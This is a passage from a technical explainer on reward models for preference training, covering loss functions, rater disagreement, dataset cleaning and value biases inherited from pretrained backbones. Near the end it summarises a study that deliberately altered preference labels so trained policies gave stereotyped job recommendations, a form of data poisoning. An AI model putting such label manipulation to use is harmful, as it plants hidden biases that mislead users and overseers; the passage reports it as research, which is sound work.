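| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best models of each type differed by only 0.3 points on a test of 2,985 pairs, which is too little to establish that regression is better. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than using all the information in the labels, including the strength of preference. Regression on all five rated qualities, including correctness and verbosity, scored 92.4, slightly lower than regression on helpfulness alone.

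The best results came from training a model to predict ratings and then training it on preferences with the scaled loss, probably because ratings and preferences contain partly different information. Neither the plain loss nor the margin loss improved on the initial regression model. Finally, extending the change in parameters between the regression model and the combined model by about half raised the combined model's score from 93.7 to 94.1.

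The advantage of the scaled loss over the margin loss may not carry over to other models. Afsharrad and colleagues trained smaller models on HelpSteer2 with both losses and tested them on RewardBench. An 8-billion-parameter Llama scored higher with the margin loss (80.2 per cent against 75.7), while a 7-billion-parameter Mistral scored higher with the scaled loss (80.0 per cent against 74.9).

### Rankings and graded choices

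When raters rank several answers, splitting the ranking into pairs treats one judgement as many. The Plackett-Luce model keeps it whole. It describes a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. If $r_1$ is the score of the top-ranked answer, $r_2$ the next, and so on,

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

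Suppose a third basil answer, C, scores −0.5, and a rater ranks A first, B second and C third. With A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the chance of picking A first is 0.61, and the chance of then picking B over C is 0.71. Multiplying these gives the full ranking a probability of 0.44, for a loss of 0.83. With only two answers, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Ordinal models deal with graded choices, and they can include ties. Afsharrad and colleagues place a set of thresholds along the line of possible score gaps, so that each stretch of the line corresponds to one grade. The probability of a grade with lower threshold $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ and upper threshold $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ is

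$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - s)$$

where $s$ is the gap between the two scores. In the simplest case there are three grades, with thresholds at −0.4 and 0.4. A gap of 0.8 then gives a 60 per cent chance that a rater prefers A, a 17 per cent chance of a tie and a 23 per cent chance that the rater prefers B. Training learns the thresholds together with the scores, so nobody has to decide in advance how much bigger "significantly better" is than "slightly better".

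The gains in accuracy are uneven. Afsharrad and colleagues compared six losses on every combination of three backbones, two datasets and two benchmarks. The loss with symmetric thresholds had the best average in seven of the twelve combinations and tied for last in one. It was clearly better at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 held-out pairs, it came within one grade of the human label 72.5 per cent of the time. Models trained with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses, with thresholds fitted afterwards, did so at most 48.7 per cent of the time.

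They also report that the ordinal model's mistakes are milder. On RewardBench, a plain Bradley-Terry model got 433 pairs wrong and put the worse answer ahead by 3.8 points on average. The ordinal model got 282 wrong, by an average of 0.5 points. The smaller number of mistakes is a real improvement, but the averages are in different units. The ordinal model's training penalized large thresholds, which tends to keep its scores close together, so some of the reduction in average error size may come from the scale.

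*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies the idea to single answers. The model keeps its word-predicting layer and assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of ratings. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. If people disagree about an answer, its distribution can have two peaks, one high and one low, which a single score can't express. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every answer's distribution has the same shape and only its position varies. A 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2 on four benchmarks, compared with 68.6 for an existing 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. The two models have different backbones, so the gain can't be attributed to the loss alone, and the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on the benchmark of human preferences, 68.3 to 63.9.

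### Ties, cycles and whether order is enough

The plain Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. Two equally good answers should get equal scores, but annotators who must choose will label one the winner. Near-ties are common. Wang and colleagues gave annotators no "equally good" option, and the average preference still rounded to zero in 22 per cent of their samples, mostly because annotators disagreed. They left those samples out of training. Meta likewise filtered out pairs with similar answers for Llama 3. Dropping these pairs removes noisy labels, but also the examples that could teach a model to score equally good answers alike. The Llama 2 helpfulness model agreed with raters only 54.7 per cent of the time, close to guessing, on pairs they had marked "negligibly better" or "unsure".

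Scores also can't represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle can arise even when every individual is consistent. Suppose three raters rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts an even split on every pair, although each pair has a two-to-one majority.

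Besides ruling out cycles, the model assumes that if people prefer A to B by two to one and B to C by two to one, they prefer A to C by exactly four to one. It is hard to tell how often real preferences break either requirement from the data that developers usually train on. Detecting a cycle takes three comparisons among the same three answers, and most answers appear in only one comparison. A ranking by a single rater can't contain a cycle.

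Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate Bradley-Terry probabilities, because any scores that put the answers in the correct order are enough to find the best one. They propose a simpler method that ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The classifier's raw output (the logarithm of the odds that an answer was chosen) serves as the score.

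The researchers compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers. An existing reward model supplied the labels and scored the chosen answers, and the researchers varied the share of wrong labels from 5 to 38 per cent. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The simulated errors followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, so a false assumption about raters can't explain why the Bradley-Terry models fell behind on noisier labels. The reward models were small and trained on fixed embeddings, so the result may not hold when training changes the whole backbone.

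The argument about order holds for best-of-n selection but not for a policy trained under a KL penalty. Suppose one reward model gives three answers scores of 2, 1 and 0, and another gives them 2, 1.9 and 0. Both rank the answers in the same order, so best-of-n selection would always pick the same one under either model. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy produces them 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the time under the first reward model, and 49, 44 and 7 per cent under the second.

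## What does "helpful" mean when raters disagree?

The losses in the previous section treat each label as evidence of which answer is better. But a label is one person's choice under one set of instructions, and developers have given raters quite different instructions.

### Instructions to raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and request help with any text-only task. At each turn, the worker picked the more helpful and honest of two replies. The researchers deliberately didn't define "helpful" and left much of that judgment to the workers, but they gave examples. If a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat, a reply that asks for a description of the pets is friendly but indirect. A reply that mentions the assistant's own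 cats and dogs is dishonest, and one that recommends a slow, controlled introduction is good. The researchers also told workers not to reward invented facts, but they expected little fact-checking, and workers often preferred replies with links that didn't work.

The project collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons. Early on, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80 per cent of the data, and the researchers chose which workers to keep mainly by how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were.

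OpenAI's labellers for InstructGPT ranked answers to prompts that other people had mostly written, so they had to guess what the user wanted. The instructions Ouyang and colleagues published, from the final evaluations, define a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention and helps solve the task. It should answer the question the user meant to ask, avoid rambling, and ask for clarification if the request is too confusing. Labellers usually put truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness in these evaluations, but they put helpfulness first when labelling the training data. The reward model therefore learned a different order of priorities from the one OpenAI used to judge the finished policy.

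Helpfulness and safety can conflict. A full answer to a question about poisoning someone is helpful in a narrow sense, but a refusal is safer. Bai and colleagues collected a second dataset in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. Reward models trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other, but a model trained on both datasets could learn both. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for *Llama 2* because a single model might struggle with the trade-off. The safety model's training mixture still included 10 per cent helpfulness data.

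NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* (2023) had about 200 annotators in the United States rate answers on helpfulness and four other qualities, with written criteria for every level of each scale. The ratings in its successor, *HelpSteer2* (2024), show what annotators took helpfulness to mean. Helpfulness correlated 0.94 with correctness (1 is a perfect correlation), 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity, down from 0.26 for verbosity in the first dataset. Answers that HelpSteer2 annotators called helpful were nearly always ones they also called correct, though a good overall impression may have raised both ratings.

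NVIDIA later recruited specialists for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which contains about 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Science questions went to people with relevant degrees, and programming questions to people who had worked as software engineers. As in the HelpSteer2 preference data, three to five annotators judged each pair and marked the strength of their preference. Each also gave a short reason. The programming instructions asked annotators to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, criteria that don't apply to general questions.

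### How often raters agree

If two raters guessed, they would pick the same answer half the time. Actual agreement is higher, but far from complete.

| Dataset | Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Labellers with one another | 72% |
| Reddit summaries | Labellers with researchers | 73% |
| Anthropic conversations | Crowdworkers with researchers | 63% |
| InstructGPT | Training labellers with one another | 72.6% |
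| InstructGPT | Newly hired labellers with one another | 77.3% |

The Anthropic figure comes from about 320 comparisons, which Bai and colleagues suspected were an unrepresentative sample. They also found that workers who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the better reply was harder to identify, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean that raters were careless.

Some disagreement goes away with more effort. On the Reddit summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent on the easiest, but about 95 per cent after discussing them. Much of the disagreement may therefore have come from oversights or different readings of the task, although some researchers may also have given way to others in discussion. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement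 with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.

HelpSteer3-Preference seems to have much higher agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But weighted kappa counts small disagreements lightly, so two annotators who each call a different answer "slightly better" are treated as close to agreement, although they chose different winners. Wang and colleagues also calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three differed widely. The score therefore reflects the consistency of the cleaned dataset more than how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

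Disagreement limits the accuracy that any reward model can reach when each test pair has one rater's label. Suppose that on every pair a share $q$ of raters prefers the more popular answer. Two random raters then agree with probability

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

An ideal model always picks the answer that most raters prefer. If two raters agree 72.6 per cent of the time, as InstructGPT's training labellers did, this model would match a random rater's label about 84 per cent of the time, and no model could expect to do better.

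The limit on a reward model's accuracy is lower if some pairs are easier than others. Suppose raters are unanimous on 45 per cent of pairs and evenly split on the rest. They still agree about 72.5 per cent of the time, but an ideal model's accuracy is also only 72.5 per cent, because it gets the easy pairs right and half of the others. The limit for this level of agreement is therefore between about 73 and 84 per cent. We can't tell where in that range it falls from the agreement rate alone, so a reward model that scores 75 per cent could be well below the limit or almost at it.

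The same arithmetic allows a reward model to agree with people more often than they agree with each other, because it can learn the majority view while each rater makes some errors of their own. Bai and colleagues' largest model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

### Cleaning 40 million pairs

Developers can raise the limit on a reward model's accuracy by checking labels more carefully, but people can't check millions of pairs. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) divided the work between people and language models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million.

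In the first stage, language models generated descriptions of about a million pairs. Each description covered the kind of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities the user probably wanted, and how to judge that particular case. For a small share of the pairs, human annotators corrected the description and chose the better answer. They had to look up factual claims in a search engine and have a language model run any code. They could also use a language model for help, but they had to make the decision themselves.

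These human labels then guided the machine labelling. In each of eight rounds, the team trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. For every pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool, but only three for a pair it got right with 70 per cent confidence. Several language models then voted on the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

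The second stage used no human labelling. The language models judged a pair again only if the best reward model so far disagreed with its existing label. The team trained another reward model on the human-verified labels alone. They kept a pair only if its label matched this model's preference and that of either the first reward model or the language-model judges.

In tests on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be noise. Filtering by people raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

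The benefit of human labels depended heavily on the procedure annotators followed. In a separate comparison, the starting model averaged 71.0. Labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. Adding the written descriptions raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 74.2. Most of the gain in this test therefore came from checking the answers.

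Adding more data did little without curation. In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 69.1 for the team's previous model on the same backbone. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of discarded pairs and added those pairs to the training data, the average rose to 88.6, so many of the original labels were probably wrong.

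This kind of filter can't distinguish mistakes from minority views. If the original rater had good reason to prefer answer B but the verified annotators would have preferred A, the filter is as likely to remove that pair as a carelessly labelled one. The remaining labels are more consistent partly because they are closer to one group's standard.

### One score for many raters

Suppose 60 of 100 raters slightly prefer basil answer A, while 40 strongly prefer B, perhaps because they grow basil in water and have no soil to test. The Bradley-Terry model fits this with a gap of

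$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

in favour of A. The gap would be the same if the 60 felt strongly and the 40 hardly cared. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B to each of the 60, and B is worth 5 points more than A to each of the 40. On average B is then worth 1.4 points more, yet A gets the higher score. Training on ratings instead of choices could in principle recover that average, provided that everyone used the rating scale in the same way.

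Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money.

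They proved that under these conditions Bradley-Terry training orders answers by their Borda count, a rule from the theory of voting. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating an alternative:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers equally likely to come up.

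This rule can put a less popular answer first. Suppose we add a third basil answer, C, and the 60 raters rank the answers A, B, C while the 40 rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60 to 40. B loses to A, but all 100 raters prefer B to C. Leaving out comparisons of an answer with itself, which don't affect the order, A's average chance of winning is 0.6, B's is 0.7 and C's is 0.2. The fitted scores put B about 0.31 ahead of A and so predict that 58 per cent of raters prefer B, but 60 per cent prefer A. Without C in the data, A would score higher than B. The order of two answers can depend on which other answers the developer collected.

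The Borda count can reward dishonesty. If the 60 raters falsely reported that they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 0.4, C's would rise to 0.5, and A would come first. Hired annotators have little reason to do this, but users whose feedback trains a product might have one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters differ only by random error, and the errors follow the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the learned order matches the order of average value. The two orders can differ when some answers divide raters more than others do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average value from comparisons alone, however many there are.

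Their proposal is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In one version the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the probability of preferring A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, another S-shaped curve from zero to one. A divisive answer can then have a wide spread, though one comparison isn't enough to reveal it. A 60 per cent preference fits a difference in means of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, and equally well a difference of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The model has to learn the spread from how similar answers do in other comparisons.

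The researchers tested the idea on Anthropic's data by mixing the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons without labelling which was which. The share of variation in value that the model attributed to the text fell to 0.53, from 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone. The drop reflected the missing labels. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one 25 per cent of the time. A version that predicted probabilities for a fixed set of scores did so 32 per cent of the time, but only 13 per cent when the researchers ranked answers by the low end of each distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 per cent, against 68.2 per cent for the ordinary model.

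In that test, the researchers knew what the hidden disagreement was and that caution was the right response to it. Ranking by the low end would also penalize a useful answer that a minority dislikes. In the Pell Grant example, it could make the chatbot even less likely to mention the grant.

### What the labels reward

Written instructions don't fully determine what a dataset teaches a model, because raters also follow preferences the instructions don't mention. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for these preferences in seven datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. They converted both answers in each pair to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes its input with a few active features, to reduce each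 difference to about four features out of 32. They used a language model to describe each feature in words and a regression to estimate how it affected an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

Predictions from the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as a trained reward model's did. Across datasets, people preferred direct, relevant answers and structured formatting, but most other preferences varied by dataset.

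| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic conversations | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Anthropic conversations | Gives advice without first asking questions | +7 |
| LMArena, a public chatbot contest | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| PRISM, conversations about values | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
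| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversy | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

The preference for advice over questions fits Anthropic's instructions, which warned against indirect replies. But OpenAI's evaluation instructions listed asking for clarification as helpful when a request is confusing. A developer who combines datasets like these may unknowingly train on conflicting definitions of helpfulness.

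When LMArena raters preferred an answer to a refusal, the answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs that showed the preference against refusals most strongly, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, with no measurable loss on other abilities. Random guessing would score 25 per cent on the safety questions.

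Other patterns come from the choice of prompts and answers. In Community Alignment, another dataset of conversations about values, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. The answers seem to have brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely explanation, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model trained on this data could learn to give lower scores to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

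Raters can only express preferences about differences they see. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction but generated the answers differently. PRISM sampled answers from 21 models, and its pairs differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment prompted one model to write four answers with diverse values, and its pairs differed more in content, such as whether the advice was practical or about attitude.

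Because Community Alignment records which annotator made each choice, Movva and colleagues could also measure how much individuals differ. The most divisive trait was using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Paragraphs lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points overall, yet an estimated 18 per cent of annotators preferred them. A model trained on this data to give each answer a single score would favour lists for everyone. Adjusting only this preference for each annotator, using up to 16 of that person's conversations, improved predictions of their other choices by about 1 per cent.

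## How much of the score comes from the underlying language model?

A reward model's scores depend on both the preference labels and the underlying language model, which was trained on far more text than any preference dataset contains. Two studies from the University of Oxford measured how much of the language model's bias remains in the scores.

### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A benchmark only shows how a reward model scores the answers it contains. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided this limit by limiting answers to one token. They asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", scored every token in the model's vocabulary as an answer, and sorted the results. This method, which they call exhaustive token search, takes about 128,000 scores for a reward model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000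 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. Many of the tokens are word fragments, bits of program code or emoji, but the search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

They searched ten open reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. Two of them, one Gemma-based and one Llama-based, can be compared closely because Yang, Ding and colleagues trained both on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with "wonder", "hope" and "sonder", which means the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as your own. The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest and also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

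At the bottom of the lists, the Gemma-based model had mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama-based model had mostly fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, and "homosexuals" had almost the lowest score in the Llama-based model's vocabulary. Christian and colleagues suspect that the preference data caused these low scores, because such words appear more often in unsafe or rejected answers than in good ones.

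The human comparison came from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and concepts. On about 7,500 items, the reward models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' ranking and 0.55 with one another. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was 320. "Black people" ranked around 200th for visitors and around 6,600th for the models. The website's visitors are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the reward models did not.

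The 2025 study gives only weak evidence that the backbone explains the differences between models. As the only predictor, sharing a backbone accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were. When the analysis also included the models' positions on RewardBench, position had a coefficient of 0.69 and the backbone 0.05. But backbone and position are hard to separate in this sample, because three of the four Gemma-based models were in the top five and all six Llama-based ones were between 10th and 20th.

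Reward models also tended to score common English words higher than rare ones. This too points to pretraining, because word frequency matters a great deal for predicting text but has little to do with whether an answer is good. Some of the effect is because positive words are more common, but after adjusting for how positive each word was, it remained in five of the ten models for "the greatest thing ever" and in eight for "the worst thing ever".

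### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured the contrast between "love" and "freedom" using word lists that psychologists had compiled for two broad kinds of value. The lists cover agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "ability", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They ranked these words by score in the same ten reward models, using 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst.

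On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, which rules out the simpler explanation that Gemma-based models give communion words high scores whatever the question.

The differences were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which psychologists call a medium effect. If two bell curves are that far apart, a random draw from the higher one is higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61 per cent of the time, so the two families overlap a lot. Even among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

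Christian and colleagues repeated the test with a second set of word lists, covering five moral concerns. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative questions. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may reflect a general tendency to score those words higher rather than a positive evaluation of what they name.

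Size is a possible confounder in this sample, because three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. The developers also used different training data and methods. So to show that the backbone was responsible, the researchers had to examine the backbones themselves and then train their own reward models.

### Tracing the difference to the backbone

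A backbone outputs a probability for every possible next token rather than a score, so the researchers used probabilities to rank 82 agency and communion nouns. They gave the same questions to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Llama ranked agency words higher on positive questions, while Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on negative questions. The pretrained versions showed the same pattern, so the difference existed before either model was trained to follow instructions.

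They also found a way to express the difference between two language models as a reward. The best policy under a KL penalty, as given earlier, is proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $\rho$ is the starting model. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Nothing in this formula requires that anyone actually trained $\pi$ from $\rho$. For almost any two language models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second:

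$$r_{1 \to 2}(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

This is called an implicit reward. If Gemma is the first model and Llama is the second, the implicit reward shows what a developer would have to reward to make Gemma answer like Llama.

The raw formula gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Llama answers "Freedom" with probability 0.5 and Gemma with probability 0.1. The logarithm of the ratio is 1.6. If a scrap of code has probability $10^{-12}$ under Llama and $10^{-20}$ under Gemma, the logarithm is 18.4, so the scrap of code would come out far ahead. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

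$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under the first model, and $q$ is its probability under the second. "Freedom" now scores 0.48, and the scrap of code scores almost zero.

To check this measure, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words ranked highest.

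In the comparison between the two small chat models, "Freedom" scored highest of the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50. "Love" scored second lowest, at −0.39, above only a formatting mark. The researchers then compared each of seven Llama models with each of three Gemma models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 comparisons, and the gap generally grew with model size. Some of that growth may come from the weighting, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on one word produces larger scores.

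An implicit reward is useful for describing how two models differ, but it may not be a good way to score answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* reports that implicit reward models tend to generalise worse than ones with a scalar head, even with the same backbone, data and loss.

### How much preference data it takes

In the controlled experiments, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one from Llama 3.2 3B and one from Gemma 2 2B, with the same data and settings. They used low-rank adapters, the plain Bradley-Terry loss and two passes through the data. One pair was trained on about 77,000 preferences collected for the Skywork reward models. Other pairs were trained on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from Unified Feedback.

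In the Skywork run, each model was saved every 1,000 steps, and each saved version was used to rank the agency and communion words again. The gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint. Over the next few checkpoints, the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors", while the Llama-based model did the opposite. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained through the end of the run.

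| Backbones | Preference pairs | Difference at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 53,000 | Clear, but smaller with more data |
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrower than at the start, but still there |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Nearly gone |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Still there |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by Yang and colleagues | Over 630,000 | Large |

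The amount of data mattered more than its source. The last two rows show that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. The reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and in the Skywork run its distance from the others did not shrink. Yang and colleagues' models were trained on far more data, but with a method designed to preserve what the backbone learned, so they do not show how the plain loss would perform with 630,000 pairs.

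Some of the difference probably survives because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the score gaps within training pairs, and few pairs require a rater to choose between something like love and something like freedom. Where the data contain no such choice, the scores depend on how the backbone already represents the two answers. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found direct evidence of this lack of contrast in standard preference datasets, where the chosen and rejected answers took nearly the same positions on contested topics such as immigration. Training on such pairs provides little signal to change a model's position.

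Developers usually choose a backbone for accuracy. Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, trained reward models from 40 chat models and found that the best backbone of a given size beat the usual Llama by between 3 and 14 per cent on RewardBench. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 were consistently ahead. A developer who switched from Llama to gain accuracy would also change which values score higher, probably without noticing. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that benchmark rank did not predict how strongly a reward model preferred gender and occupational stereotypes.

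### The limits of one-word answers

People rarely ask an assistant for the greatest thing ever in one word. In a 300-word answer about basil, a preference for communion words might have no measurable effect on the score, or might favour a warmer tone. The 2025 study began to examine longer answers with a search that repeatedly swaps one token for another that raises the score. The highest-scoring two- and three-token answers it found for the small Gemma-based model were the words "love" and "life" in capitals with formatting marks around them. A longer search produced an ungrammatical string that included "authentic Love". This suggests the preference is not confined to single tokens, but the study did not test the difference between model families on longer answers.

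Single tokens also make some results hard to interpret. "Cur" and "Har" are among the tokens that most distinguish Llama from Gemma, and they are probably the beginnings of "Curiosity" and "Harmony". "Harmony" is a communion word, though "Har" appears on Llama's side.

The controlled runs used models with only 2 or 3 billion parameters and trained adapters instead of all the weights. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the difference. The difference also seems to appear in larger public reward models, but those comparisons are not controlled.

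The 2026 study measures how much reward models differ from one another, but it has no human standard for the right balance between agency and communion to compare them with. Two models could therefore converge while one or both move away from what people prefer.

### How much reaches the policy

Even a modest gap in scores can matter once a policy trains on it. The Llama-based model that put "freedom" first scores it at 3.36 and "love" at 2.28. The best policy would multiply the odds of "freedom" against "love" by 2.9 with $\beta$ at 1, and by about 48,000 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Real training stops well short of the best policy, and most prompts don't offer such a direct choice.

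The clearest test would be to train the same policy twice, once against each of two reward models that differ only in their backbones. Neither of the Oxford studies did this, so the evidence on policies is indirect.

Some evidence suggests that the policy's starting point matters more. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama policies on two preference datasets. They asked the policies what a speaker would say in awkward situations, such as when a friend has baked a bad cake, and used the choices to estimate how much weight each policy gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both. Qwen put more weight than Llama on being informative throughout training. All the reinforcement-learning runs used ArmoRM as the reward model, so its backbone can't explain the differences that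 remained between those policies.

One measure, how informative rather than kind the speaker wants to seem, suggests that the shared reward model had an influence. All four policies trained with ArmoRM ended near 0.7, on a scale where 1 is fully informative. With direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, Qwen ended close to 1 and Llama ended lower.

Bhatia and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on example answers set most of a policy's positions on contested topics. In one Llama model, this fine-tuning raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on a standard dataset then moved positions by 0 to 20 points, depending on the topic. But preference training did change the policy's positions when the researchers built preference pairs whose answers clearly differed in values.

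Preference training can also have larger effects with ordinary data. *where do llm values come from* followed Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, through each stage of training. The model's values changed substantially during direct preference optimisation, which made it less cautious about harmful requests. They changed much less during the final reinforcement-learning stage, but that stage used only rewards that a program could check, so the result provides little evidence about learned reward models.

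A strong enough bias in a reward model can reach the policy. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) altered preference labels to favour recommending stereotypically male jobs to men and female jobs to women. They trained ordinary reward models on these labels, used the models to pick the best answers from a fixed pool, and fine-tuned policies on those answers. The more labels they altered, the more often the policies gave stereotyped job recommendations, and the bias spread to film recommendations, which were not in the training data. They made this bias deliberately strong through the labels, whereas a preference inherited from the underlying language model is weaker. An inherited preference could still reach a policy the same way, and a policy built on the same model family as its reward model would already have a similar preference.

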